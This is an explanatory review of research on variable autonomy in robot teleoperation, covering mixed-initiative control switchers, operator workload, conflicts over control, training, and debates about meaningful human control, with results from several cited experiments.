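A person may save little time by taking over from a robot that already drives well. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), a wheeled robot travelled between two points, either autonomously or driven by a person watching the camera feeds. With no other robots around, autonomy was on average 5.1% slower, or 1.5% slower when planning time was excluded. When two other robots were moving about, the autonomous times varied much more than the human driver's, so a person might have helped on the worst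 trips. The researchers did not test switching. They saw the advantage of autonomy as its ability to control several robots at once, which they found too demanding for one operator.

Other recent studies include switching but don't test it against both fixed levels. *Sharing but Not Caring* compared switching only with shared control, in two simulator experiments with final samples of 20 people each. The two methods gave similar results, even in the second experiment, when participants also had to spot animals in a forest while driving. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) included remote, autonomous and combined control of a household robot, but it studied people's impressions. The robot's developer was the remote operator, and the study took place in a mock home based on the rules of a robot competition.

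The outdoor missions that Robinson and colleagues ran in Brisbane are closer to a field test, though none used teleoperation alone. The robots found nine more objects when an operator could take over, and seven of those came from the pair of missions with the narrow passage. In the other five pairs, the robots found 76 objects when an operator could take over and 74 when one could not. A short experiment without the narrow passage would have shown almost no benefit from letting an operator take over.

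## Who should decide when control changes hands?

The operator may be too busy to decide when to change a robot's level of autonomy. For example, an operator marking a victim's position on a floor plan may not notice that the robot has stopped, let alone press the button that would let it drive on. Software can react quickly when a robot stops, but it may be unable to tell whether the operator has neglected the robot or parked it to read a sign.

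Letting both the operator and the robot switch control does not obviously reduce the operator's workload. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* (Small, Lee and Mann, 2018) compares what each arrangement demands of the operator. Under human-initiative control, the operator has to judge when to switch. Robot-initiative control removes that judgement, but the operator must still follow the changes and be ready to drive at any time. Under mixed-initiative control, the operator has to do all of this and also decide whether to overrule the robot. By this reasoning, mixed-initiative control should be the most demanding arrangement. It could still feel easier if operators trust the software to step in and so worry less about the robot.

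Giving the machine authority to switch control may also be justified even if it does not improve ordinary performance. Chiou and colleagues point out in their paper on mixed-initiative control that an operator who has lost the radio link or been injured cannot make the switch. Their experiments studied the more common problem of an operator who is present but busy, and did not test such emergencies.

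### How a switcher can measure progress

Chiou and colleagues built a switcher for a robot with two levels of autonomy, teleoperation and autonomous driving to a point on the map. The switcher runs in the background and monitors whichever level is in use.

It relies on a route planner, which they call the "expert". The expert receives the robot's position, its destination and a map of the building, finds the shortest feasible route, and calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. It ignores any obstacle missing from the map, so it gives an optimistic standard that the robot can match only if nothing gets in the way. The switcher then compares the two speeds:

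error = expert's speed − robot's actual speed

The error ranges from 0 to 0.1 metres per second. The robot can drive at 0.4 metres per second but cannot reach that speed instantly, so the expert's target speed is never more than 0.1 metres per second above the current speed.

A robot that slows down briefly for a corner does not need rescuing. To filter out such moments, the switcher keeps a running average in which the latest error counts for 6%:

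new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average

If a robot that has been keeping up with the expert suddenly stops, and the error jumps to 0.1, the average error rises to 0.006 after one reading, 0.046 after ten and 0.074 after 22.

Chiou and colleagues derived the 6% weight and a threshold of 0.07 from human behaviour. They replayed the recorded drives from their 2016 maze experiment, in which only the operators could switch control, and searched for the settings that best matched when the operators had switched. They penalised each predicted switch that no operator had made. The switcher therefore imitates the operators' timing, whether or not that timing was good.

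Their initial version changed the level whenever the average passed the threshold. In a small pilot experiment it switched so often that they judged it intrusive and impractical. They replaced it with a version that uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. An average error of 0.07, for example, is 67% "medium" and 25% "large". The switcher then applies three rules:

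1. If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of trouble.

The fuzzy version applies the rule that best fits the situation. When the robot is not reversing, "large" fits better than "medium" once the average exceeds about 0.074, so the fuzzy version amounts to a slightly higher threshold with an exception for reversing. That exception is the only part of the rules that accounts for what the driver may be trying to do.

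The switcher gives control to the navigation software when the operator is making poor progress, and to the operator when the software is making poor progress. An alarm, a spoken announcement and an on-screen message alert the operator to the change. The switcher then resets the average and cannot act again for a couple of seconds. This assumes that whoever receives control can solve the problem, and that the operator is willing to give up or accept control.

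### The switcher in the maze

Seven months after the 2016 experiment, 16 of its participants returned to the same simulated maze, with the same sensor noise and task of comparing rotated objects on cards. Each did one trial under mixed-initiative control and one under robot-initiative control, in varying order. Chiou and colleagues compared the results with the same people's earlier results under human-initiative control.

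| Average result | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per set of cards | 40.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Both arrangements with the switcher were significantly better than human-initiative control on time, speed with the cards and workload, but the differences in collisions were not significant. With the switcher, people finished the cards about as fast as they did with no robot to look after (34 seconds). One participant explained that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

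Learning may account for part of the switcher's apparently strong results, because everyone had done the human-initiative trial months earlier and had already driven through the maze and practised with the cards. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that learning cannot explain everything, because people under robot-initiative control could not change the autonomy level and so could not benefit from having learned when to do so. However, practice at steering, knowledge of the route and familiarity with the cards would help under any arrangement.

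Under mixed-initiative control, the switcher made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes per trial, and it made none for four of the 16 people. This is another reason for doubt, because about one extra intervention per trial seems unlikely to save 44 seconds. People may have worked better because they knew the switcher was there, which would also fit the lower workload.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) later avoided the problem of order in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* by assigning ten people to human-initiative control and another ten to mixed-initiative control in a simulated search for a victim. The two groups took almost the same time in their first trial (291 and 292 seconds) and in their fifth (280 and 282). Average workload was higher in the mixed-initiative group (37.5 compared with 31.0), but not significantly. With ten people in each group, the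 experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, an advantage as large as the one in the maze should have shown up at least partly, so learning probably accounts for much of that advantage.

The maze results are more convincing about how often people need to switch. Under robot-initiative control, trips with about three changes were faster than people had managed with ten. Those who switched often under human-initiative control also did so under mixed-initiative control (r = 0.85), which suggests that the number of changes depends as much on personal habit as on the task.

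### When the operator and the switcher disagree

Chiou and colleagues next tested the switcher on a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers searched offices and an open area for victims and hazards. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After leaving each search area, the operator had to mark on a paper floor plan what the robot had found and how it had got there, as rescue operators do. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

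Each person did the search three times, in varying order, so learning should have affected the three arrangements about equally.

| Average result | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 327.9 | 349.5 | 366.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 25.9 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| Changes of level | 9.1 | 15.1 | none possible |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. People made about as many mistakes on the floor plan, and spent about as long on it, under all three. The switcher showed no benefit over a button here, although it had seemed very helpful in the maze.

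Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflict for control, in which the operator and the machine repeatedly reverse each other's changes of autonomy level. The expert's route led to the centre of each search area, where the operator could see everything. But some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read the letters or get better light on it, and others struggled to squeeze past the box. The robot then made little progress along the expert's route, so the switcher gave control to the navigation software. If operators had not finished, they pressed the button to take it back.

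The software correctly measured progress towards the centre of the room, but the operator had briefly set that goal aside. A more accurate speed measurement would not have helped. The exception for reversing did not help either, because an operator approaching a sign drives forwards. The pause of a couple of seconds after each change was too short because exploring took longer.

The counts of changes fit this explanation. The switcher made 3.4 changes per trial, leaving 11.7 by the operators, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. If they reversed most of the switcher's changes, we would expect about that many extra. Trials in which the switcher intervened more often also took longer (r = 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or people who were already struggling may have triggered the switcher more often.

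Many participants generally trusted the switcher because it sometimes stepped in sensibly, but they also found it intrusive and felt they could not drive freely. Some thought it redundant because pressing the button themselves was easy enough. Chiou and colleagues compare these reactions with research on shared control by Dragan and Srinivasa, who found that forceful assistance harms performance and annoys users when it is wrong.

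### Giving the switcher information about the operator

To avoid such conflicts, the software needs some indication of what the operator is doing. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added two sources of information to the switcher. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to detect whether they are facing the control screen. A second program estimates how likely it is that the operator is driving the robot to each possible destination, based on the robot's distance from it and the direction the robot is pointing.

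They ranked the rules by importance, with safety at the top. If the operator is looking away while the robot is driving itself, the robot keeps control. If the operator is looking away while steering a moving robot, the navigation software takes over. If the operator is watching and seems to be exploring something of interest, the switcher does not intervene. It uses the error and the three original rules only when none of these rules applies.

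The top rule fixes a weakness of the older design. If the navigation software got stuck while the operator was busy with another task, the older switcher would hand control to the operator, who would not respond. The robot would stand still, the error would grow again, and the switcher would return control to the same stuck software. Under the new rules, the switcher at least does not hand control to an operator who is looking elsewhere.

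Thirteen people tried both versions at a simulated disaster site, where they had to inspect several points of interest. This task encouraged the kind of exploration that had caused trouble in the offices.

| Average result | Original switcher | With information about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
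| Changes of level | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Time (seconds) | 283 | 272 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.7 | 40.0 |

Conflicts, collisions and changes of level all fell significantly, but time and workload did not. The fall in collisions matters most, because it shows that conflict for control can be dangerous as well as irritating. According to Panagopoulos and colleagues, people often hit things in narrow spaces while trying to keep control of a robot that the software kept taking over.

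The improved version still produced a conflict about once a minute, down from one every half minute. It also has limited information, since an operator can face the screen while thinking about something else, or look down at a map that helps them drive. The program that estimates destinations chooses from a set of possible goals, so an operator who spots something unexpected may again appear to be making no progress.

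Panagopoulos and colleagues mention another approach, by Owan and others, in which either the operator or the robot can propose a change of control, but the other must consent. This should prevent them from repeatedly overriding each other, but an overloaded operator may still be too busy to consent.

### What operators lose when the robot decides

When the robot decides when to switch control, its operator may know less about the situation, even if the robot switches at sensible moments. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2025) compared human-initiative and robot-initiative control in a simulated office. People either steered the robot or monitored it from a distance while it drove, and did a secondary task at the same time. Robot-initiative control made the work more efficient and reduced workload,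 but people had poorer situation awareness than under human-initiative control.

Research on the out-of-the-loop problem would predict this. An operator who must decide when to switch has a reason to keep following the robot, and robot-initiative control reduces workload partly by removing that effort. The lower workload in the maze under robot-initiative control may have come with a similar loss of situation awareness, which Chiou and colleagues did not measure.

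How much the loss of awareness matters depends on what the operator has to do next. In a familiar office, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, the more efficient arrangement may well be better. Awareness matters more in a damaged building, where the operator may suddenly have to steer the robot away from a shaft. However, Arie and colleagues measured perceived awareness, and operators with less to do may feel less informed without being so. Asking operators where the robot was and what it was about to do would have been a stronger test.

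### Switching when the operator is overloaded

Poor progress is an indirect sign that the operator needs help. Estimating the operator's workload is more direct. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) tried this in *SAHRTA*, using tasks that NASA developed to imitate flying a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants kept a moving circle on target, reset lights and gauges, managed fuel tanks and answered radio calls. Each task had its own screen, and participants had to walk from one to another.

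The software estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise over the previous 30 seconds. It produced separate estimates for mental, physical, visual, auditory and speech workload, and used them to predict performance one minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. It automated the tasks the person was not doing if predicted performance fell below 0.70, or if three estimates in a row indicated overload. It handed them back to the person if predicted performance rose above 0.85, or if three estimates in a row indicated underload.

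These settings reduce pointless switching. A single odd workload reading cannot trigger a change, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.85 keeps the automation from switching on and off when the prediction wavers around one value. Heard and colleagues compare the problem to tuning any control system. If the software reacts too quickly, it oscillates, and the operator has to keep checking who is doing what. If it checks only every five minutes, an operator may stay overloaded for that long.

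In the pilot study, ten people worked without the adaptive software and eight worked with it. During the busiest periods, those without it rated their workload at 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 15.2 for those with it. Average performance in those periods was 0.56 without the software and 0.77 when it automated tasks. These figures are only a rough indication, because the groups were small and the researchers divided the eight people further to test several versions of the software. The two groups gave nearly identical NASA-TLX workload ratings at the end of the session.

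One version changed how people interacted with the system without automating any tasks. For instance, when people were overloaded, it let them change a radio frequency by voice so they did not have to walk to another screen. Performance in the busiest periods averaged 0.72, almost as good as with automation. If this holds up in larger studies, a machine that detects overload could often help without taking control, and so without risking a conflict.

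The software would also find it harder to estimate workload in the field. Its estimate depended on what the person was doing, which it inferred from the last key or joystick they had touched. That wouldn't work when a rescue operator is talking to the team leader and not touching any controls.

### Showing the operator when the robot needs help

Another option is to leave the decision to the operator and make it easier. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) borrowed the health bar from video games. Their bar showed a simulated robot's health as a single number between 0 and 1, which fell as noise, rough ground and other problems impaired the robot. The bar was green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7 and red below 0.5.

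Eight people drove the robot with and without the bar while comparing rotated objects. With the bar, they steered by hand for 65% of the time that the robot was "unhealthy", compared with 45% without it. They didn't finish any sooner, and their accuracy at comparing objects fell from 95% to 90%. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the bar to make it easier to decide when to switch, but it seems to have given people one more thing to watch. The researchers had told participants to put the robot first, so the small loss of accuracy may have been acceptable.

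The comparison is also weak because people used the bar in one arena and did without it in another, so differences between the arenas may have influenced the results. Participants' comments are still useful to designers. Red and green were easy to act on, but one person did not know what to do when the bar was amber, and another at first mistook the number for a timer.

Another limitation of a health bar is that it shows the operator when the robot is in difficulty, but not whether a person could do any better. On the rocky slope that Senaratne and colleagues described, the robot was visibly struggling, but it rolled over only after the operators had taken control.

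### Agreeing on the changes in advance

When a job is predictable, people can decide before it starts who will do which part. Small, Lee and Mann call this "assigned responsibility". A manager or robot specialist breaks the job into steps and gives each step a level of autonomy. During the work, software checks the robot's sensors to see whether a step is complete, then moves to the next step and sets its planned level of autonomy. The operator knows in advance who is responsible for each step and when there will be time for a break.

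Twenty people tested the system by guiding a real robot around a mock industrial site to close four valves. In the version closest to the idea, the operator chose waypoints and the robot drove between them. The operator then lined the robot up with the valve, and the robot closed it by itself.

| Control | Workload | Average time (seconds) | Failures out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 46.4 | 236.4 | 0 |
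| Manual steps, with software tracking progress | 40.2 | 180.4 | 1 |
| Planned mixture of manual and automatic steps | 37.7 | 174.0 | 12 |
| All steps automatic | 22.0 | 104.7 | 15 |

The planned mixture was much faster than teleoperation, but most of that improvement came from software that could confirm a valve was closed, not from changing the level of autonomy. With this confirmation, people who did every step by hand were almost as fast, because they no longer had to keep testing the valve. Adding automatic steps saved only another six seconds and caused many more failures, mostly because the robot lost track of its position. Workload was significantly lower only when the robot did everything.

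Planning the changes did not prevent conflict over control either. The software treated the robot as correctly lined up as soon as its camera detected the valve, and then started the automatic step. Operators who wanted to improve the robot's position were locked out and had to watch it struggle from a poor starting point. Some tried to hide the valve from the camera until they were ready.

These operators knew exactly what would happen next, but the software marked the step as finished at a different time than they would have. Small and colleagues suggest letting the operator confirm that the robot is ready, which would solve this with little extra effort because the operator is already paying attention at that point. Even with this confirmation, the plan would be limited, because a rescue team rarely knows the steps of its job in advance and the tested system had no procedure for recovering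 from errors.

### Surprise and the time needed to resume control

An operator who has not noticed a change in the robot's level of autonomy may give commands that suit the previous level. Human-factors researchers call this a mode error. For example, the operator might push the joystick to avoid a wall without realising that it no longer controls the robot, or keep their hands off because they think the robot is still driving itself.

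*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) tested how such errors depend on who makes the change. Seventeen students controlled water levels in a fictional plant, watched four gauges and responded to a coloured bar. The computer could take over the gauges. Depending on the condition, the student made the changes, or the computer made some or all of them when performance rose or fell past a set level.

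Students did about equally well on the main task under all the arrangements. Overall performance was best when the computer could turn the automation on and only the student could turn it off, but students relied heavily on the automation under that arrangement. They also made a higher proportion of mode errors when the computer turned the automation on, and especially when the computer turned it both on and off.

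In a second experiment, Montgomery modified the arrangement with changes in both directions so that the computer signalled when a change was due and the student carried it out. This reduced the proportion of mode errors, presumably because people are unlikely to miss a change they have just made. Errors also fell when the computer waited for a sustained change in performance instead of reacting as soon as performance crossed a threshold. Nobody in these experiments controlled a robot, but the remedy would be easy to copy. A robot could prompt the operator and take over only if no answer came within a few seconds, which would also cover an operator who had collapsed or lost the radio link.

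To take over after noticing a change, the operator still has to look back at the screen, work out where the robot is and what it was trying to do, and start steering. Panagopoulos and colleagues note that this can take longer after a long spell on another task, or when the operator is stressed or tired. In driving experiments by Saxby and colleagues, people were still slow to respond to danger more than two minutes after taking the wheel.

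The office experiment allows a rough estimate of how much time each change adds in more ordinary conditions. Mixed-initiative trials had six more changes than human-initiative trials and lasted 21.6 seconds longer. If the extra changes caused the entire delay, each one added 3.6 seconds. The difference in time may be due to chance, and most of these operators were already watching the screen, so the figure is little help in estimating the delay for somebody who has been doing something else for ten minutes.

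The robot's behavior during a handover matters as much as how long the handover takes. In the system by Small and colleagues, a robot that reaches a manual step waits for its operator, so a slow return normally only delays the task. They add that this works only if the automatic step ends in a stable state. A wheeled robot on a flat floor can wait indefinitely, but a robot halfway up a staircase should get to the top or back down before it hands over.

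### How much training operators need

Variable autonomy gives operators more to learn than a single level does. They must learn to steer, to judge when the navigation software will fail, and to predict when the switcher will intervene. Chiou and colleagues' paper on learning describes an earlier study in which some participants rejected the more autonomous levels after 20 minutes of familiarisation and some practice, possibly because they did not understand them well enough.

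Before the experiment, their own participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision. They then repeated the same mission five times. After about 75 minutes in all, their performance had not levelled off. They were roughly ten seconds faster than in their first trial, but still seven to ten seconds slower than an experienced operator, who took about 272 seconds.

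The expert also used autonomy less, for about 60% of the time, compared with more than three quarters for the participants in their last trial. Novices may rely on autonomy because they steer badly, and so get little practice at steering, which they will need to do when autonomy fails. This explanation is tentative, because there was only one expert, who was also one of the experimenters.

Participants using the switcher seemed to change autonomy levels less often by the fifth trial, although the evidence for this depends on a lenient statistical test. The switcher itself intervened about once every two trials. Chiou and colleagues think people may have been learning to rely on it. Such reliance is useful only if operators judge correctly when the switcher will work. An operator who has seen it rescue a neglected robot five times may expect it to do so again where the navigation software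 fails.

Chiou and colleagues recommend introducing the controls, the autonomy levels and the task one at a time, and training people until their performance is steady rather than for a fixed period. They also admit that their experiment lacked surprise, because participants had practised with the noise and the secondary task and knew to expect both, although the timing was random. Training for real missions would have to include unannounced failures.

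Nuclear plants and other employers with regular operators could provide that much practice, but this is less realistic for rescue teams that rarely use a robot. In one study, people had 20 minutes to get familiar with the system. The researchers admitted that this was not enough, but considered it realistic because such operators would train once and then use the robot infrequently. For such teams, a plain button and a robot that stops safely may work better than a switcher whose behaviour takes hours to learn.

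## Is balancing human control against robot autonomy the right aim?

The usual case for variable autonomy is based on a single scale, from teleoperation to full autonomy. More autonomy is assumed to leave the person with less to do and less control. Designers then have to find the best point on the scale for each stage of a mission. Some critics reject the scale, and with it the idea that designers have to trade human control for robot autonomy.

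### Objections to a single scale

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) list mistaken beliefs about autonomy, starting with the belief that it has only one dimension. They separate a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to take care of itself, from its self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A drone that can inspect a whole site by itself but needs permission to take off is highly self-sufficient but not very self-directed. A search robot that has lost its radio link is entirely self-directed, whether or not it can take care of itself.

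When an operator changes a robot's level of autonomy, only the robot's freedom to use its existing abilities changes. A higher level therefore helps only if the robot can already handle the situation.

Bradshaw also argues that a more autonomous system does not necessarily need less human control and tends to create new, mentally demanding work. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point to military buyers, who may expect automation to reduce staffing, training and errors. The experiments on workload only partly support this, because operators in most of them rated their total workload lower. The warning about training is better supported, since variable autonomy gives operators more to learn.

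Another objection is to the idea that people and robots should each do what they do best. Human-factors researchers have drawn up lists of what people and machines are good at since the early 1950s. In a 2002 paper, Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised this approach, arguing that automating one task changes the rest of the job and creates new tasks that may not suit the person. Suppose a designer has the robot steer because it is precise, and has the operator handle surprises because people are adaptable. The operator then spends most of the time watching for rare failures, which people do badly.

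This is a problem for software that gives control to whoever it predicts will do better. An operator who steers well when fully engaged may steer badly after an hour of doing something else. Designers could still divide tasks by ability, but they would have to estimate the operator's current ability, which is much harder than consulting a list.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman replaces the single scale with two dimensions, human control and automation, and argues that a system can be high on both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer choose the picture and override the settings. The outdoor missions by Robinson and colleagues came close to this combination, since operators mostly directed robots that drove themselves.

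For a single decision, however, human control and robot autonomy do trade off. If the operator steers left and the software steers right, either one of them prevails or the robot does something in between that may suit neither. The conflicts for control in Chiou and colleagues' office experiment were of this kind. Shneiderman's argument works well for a whole job, in which the person and the robot can control different things, but it does not remove the need to decide who steers when both could.

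### Designing for interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, suggest that designers concentrate on what the person and the robot need from each other. They want robots to be more like teammates and less like teleoperated tools or independent machines. Slides from IHMC (2017), the institute where Johnson worked, distinguish between required and opportunistic dependencies. A dependency is required if one party cannot do its part without the other, and opportunistic if that party could manage alone but would do better with help.

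*Coactive Design* names three requirements for supporting these dependencies. Observability means each party can find out what it needs to know about the other, predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do, and directability means each can influence the other's actions.

A firefighting robot in Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, is a useful worked example, although Verhagen developed it with a different design method. The robot has to map smoke-filled rooms and find victims. Its laser scanner can measure distances, but its software doesn't recognise victims or doors. The operator can recognise them but finds it hard to steer by a blurred camera picture. They work together in a repeating cycle:

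1. The robot scans its surroundings and draws a map.
2. The operator looks at the map and the camera picture, and marks any victims, doors and obstacles on the map.
3. The software gives each nearby spot a score from 0 to 1, using 22 rules drawn from discussions with firefighters. A spot scores very high, for instance, if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to a door and a victim.
4. The robot proposes the three best spots, and a chart shows the reasons for the scores.
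5. The operator chooses one, and the robot drives there while avoiding obstacles.

The robot can't make sensible proposals without the operator's marks, and the operator relies on the robot's map to see the layout of the room. The map and chart make the robot's reasoning observable. Its next movement is predictable because the operator has just chosen the destination, and the operator's marks and choices make the robot directable. Both contribute to every movement, so nobody has to decide which of them is in control.

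Verhagen compared this system, called TEAMS, with teleoperation. Four people used both to search small mock-ups made of moving boxes, with waste bins standing in for victims, for up to 15 minutes each. Another 26 people watched videos of someone using the two systems and rated what they saw.

| Result | Teleoperation | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes (median, 4 users) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored (median, 4 users) | 87.5% | 37.5% |
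| Victims found (median, 4 users) | 75% | 33% |
| Operator's workload (mean, 26 viewers) | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Usability (mean, 26 viewers) | 64.6 | 47.0 |

The four users liked TEAMS and found the joystick frustrating, but the viewers preferred teleoperation. Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way for non-experts to judge teamwork with a robot, because viewers cannot feel how hard it is to steer. That may be true, but the users found less than half as many victims with TEAMS as with teleoperation. The joystick moved the robot only in short, fixed steps, so smoother steering might have widened the gap. With only four users, the figures for crashes, rooms and victims are all very uncertain.

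The proposed spots were only 2 to 14 seconds' drive away, which probably explains some of the slowness. The robot needed another decision after each drive, so its neglect time was very short, and an operator could hardly have looked after a second robot or had a long conversation with the team leader. A design in which the operator and robot both contribute to every step can work well for one robot and still not free the operator for other tasks.

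A firefighting expert who watched the videos preferred TEAMS but thought it would probably work best combined with teleoperation, which would make it a form of variable autonomy, because the three proposals might not always be good enough. Kruijff et al. (2012), who worked on robots for disaster response, also see the two ideas as compatible. They quote a "law" named after Robin Murphy, who studied the robots at the World Trade Center, that any robot in the field will be less autonomous than its designers intended and will therefore have too few ways to coordinate with people. Changing the level of autonomy is one way to deal with this shortfall.

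### Why designers still use levels

Designers and regulators need a short way to describe who does what. The SAE J3016 standard for driving automation runs from Level 0, where a person drives, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself under any conditions. Reinmund and colleagues also describe a framework by Beer and others that lists what the person and the robot do at each of ten levels. At the "batch processing" level, for example, both monitor the surroundings, the person sets the goals and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out. A designer can learn much more from a description like this than from the level's position on a scale.

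Levels also make experiments possible. Chiou and colleagues could compare switching levels with staying at one because they had defined two levels that every participant used in the same way. Two networks of dependencies that differ in a dozen respects would be harder to compare. A few named modes are also easy to explain to operators.

Even some critics of automation accept that levels of automation matter in design. Endsley, who formulated the automation conundrum, published "Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design" in 2018. Designers can reasonably use levels to describe duties, but a higher level does not necessarily mean that the robot needs less human attention or that the person has less responsibility.

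### Adapting to people's needs and winning their trust

Some researchers want variable autonomy for reasons that have little to do with relieving an operator. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps older people take their medication. A spoken reminder at set times may be enough for one person, while someone with dementia may need the robot to move around the house and do more by itself. A person may also need more help as their condition gets worse.

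Only the last case is variable autonomy under the reviewers' own definition, because the level of autonomy changes for one user while the robot is in service. Setting up two robots differently for two people is ordinary customisation. The change would happen over months, not minutes as in a rescue mission, so switching time would hardly matter.

The measures of success are different as well. A robot that does too little may let someone miss a dose, and one that does too much may take away their sense of independence, so the fastest or least demanding arrangement is not necessarily the best. Deciding who should change the level of autonomy is also harder. A person with dementia may be unable to judge how much help they need, but a robot that takes over without their agreement could cause the loss of independence it should prevent. Family members or care staff may have to be involved, and the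 usual categories of human-initiative, robot-initiative and mixed-initiative control leave open which human has the authority.

Another motive for variable autonomy is acceptance. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, describes emergency responders as often sceptical of autonomous systems. It recommends variable autonomy as a middle ground that would let them get used to autonomous functions gradually while a person stays involved. This is plausible, given that operators at Fukushima did not use their robots' autonomous functions. But the recommendation is based on observing the exercise, and acceptance is useful only if the functions work. A responder who first tries the autonomous mode in thick smoke and sees it fail may trust it less than before.

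### Does variable autonomy make people accountable?

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy can give people "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Such control requires more than a person's presence, because someone who approves a machine's decisions may know too little to judge them or have no power over the parts that matter.

In the philosophical account they use, control is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons. For example, a fire robot should change its behaviour if a room it was going to flood turns out to contain a victim. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility.

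Their argument for variable autonomy then runs as follows:

1. Meaningful control requires responsibility (people know and carry out their duties beforehand), accountability (someone can answer for what happened afterwards) and transparency (people can get the information they need).
2. A system with variable autonomy works only if its designers have decided which functions can change hands, who may change them and under what conditions.
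3. It also works only if the person taking over can quickly find out what is happening and what needs attention.
4. The decisions in step 2 assign responsibility and make it possible to establish later who should answer for an action. The information in step 3 provides transparency.
5. Designing for variable autonomy therefore helps to produce meaningful human control.

Methnani and colleagues illustrate this with the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands, sometimes despite better credit scores. When customers complained, staff told them that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues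 say that with variable autonomy, a trained employee could have taken over a disputed decision, examined it and explained it.

The argument is right that designers of a good system have to decide who does what, but a system can switch levels without meeting the standard in step 4. Switching levels on the robot in Chiou's maze took only a button press, and did not require anyone to record who was in control or why. Variable autonomy can therefore support accountability when it is carefully designed, but it does not ensure it.

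The Apple Card example has a similar weakness. Customers needed a proper appeal, with an employee who could see the reasons for a decision and correct it. A bank could offer that with a lending system whose level of autonomy never changes. It might be easier to hold someone accountable for a robot that always worked at one level, with a good record of its actions and a named supervisor, than for a robot whose control switched 15 times in six minutes. Reinmund and colleagues raise this concern, asking who should be accountable if control can change unexpectedly.

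Methnani and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not respond to a request to take over, or may be unable to do so without disruption, which could be disastrous in a high-risk situation. They did not test their proposal. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that reasons can fail to settle what should be done, which makes both conditions, tracking and tracing, harder to meet. If there are equally good reasons to search for a victim and to pull the firefighters out, it is unclear which choice would show that a robot was responding to human reasons.

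### Leaving moral decisions to people in a fire

One way to apply the argument is to let the robot make ordinary decisions and leave moral ones to a person, which is roughly how *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines meaningful human control. Under this definition, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as when a guided torpedo hits the target they chose, but it may not make one itself. The paper adds that designers must not give the person an impossible task.

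In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) describe a robot that estimates how morally sensitive a situation is, passes sensitive decisions to the operator and makes the others itself. The operator can take back any decision. To find ways to measure whether this arrangement works, the researchers held a single online discussion of about 90 minutes with five experts on meaningful human control, from law, engineering, human factors and computer science. The study involved no robots or firefighters. The researchers presented six deliberately provocative statements, and one researcher analysed the transcript for themes.

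The experts thought of meaningful control as a matter of degree, and agreed that one good or bad outcome does not show whether it was present. All five disagreed with the statement that a robot is still under meaningful control if its operator knows a decision is morally sensitive but is too overloaded to intervene. One described this as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". Workload therefore matters for accountability as well as performance.

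They also discussed how to score the operator's interventions. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten moral decisions for itself, and the operator takes back seven of them along with seven harmless decisions. The operator's hit rate is 70%, but only half of the 14 interventions were necessary. Two experts considered the hit rate important and the unnecessary interventions much less so. This makes sense if the only aim is to keep moral decisions with people. But an operator could get a perfect hit rate by taking back every decision, which would remove the benefit of an autonomous robot.

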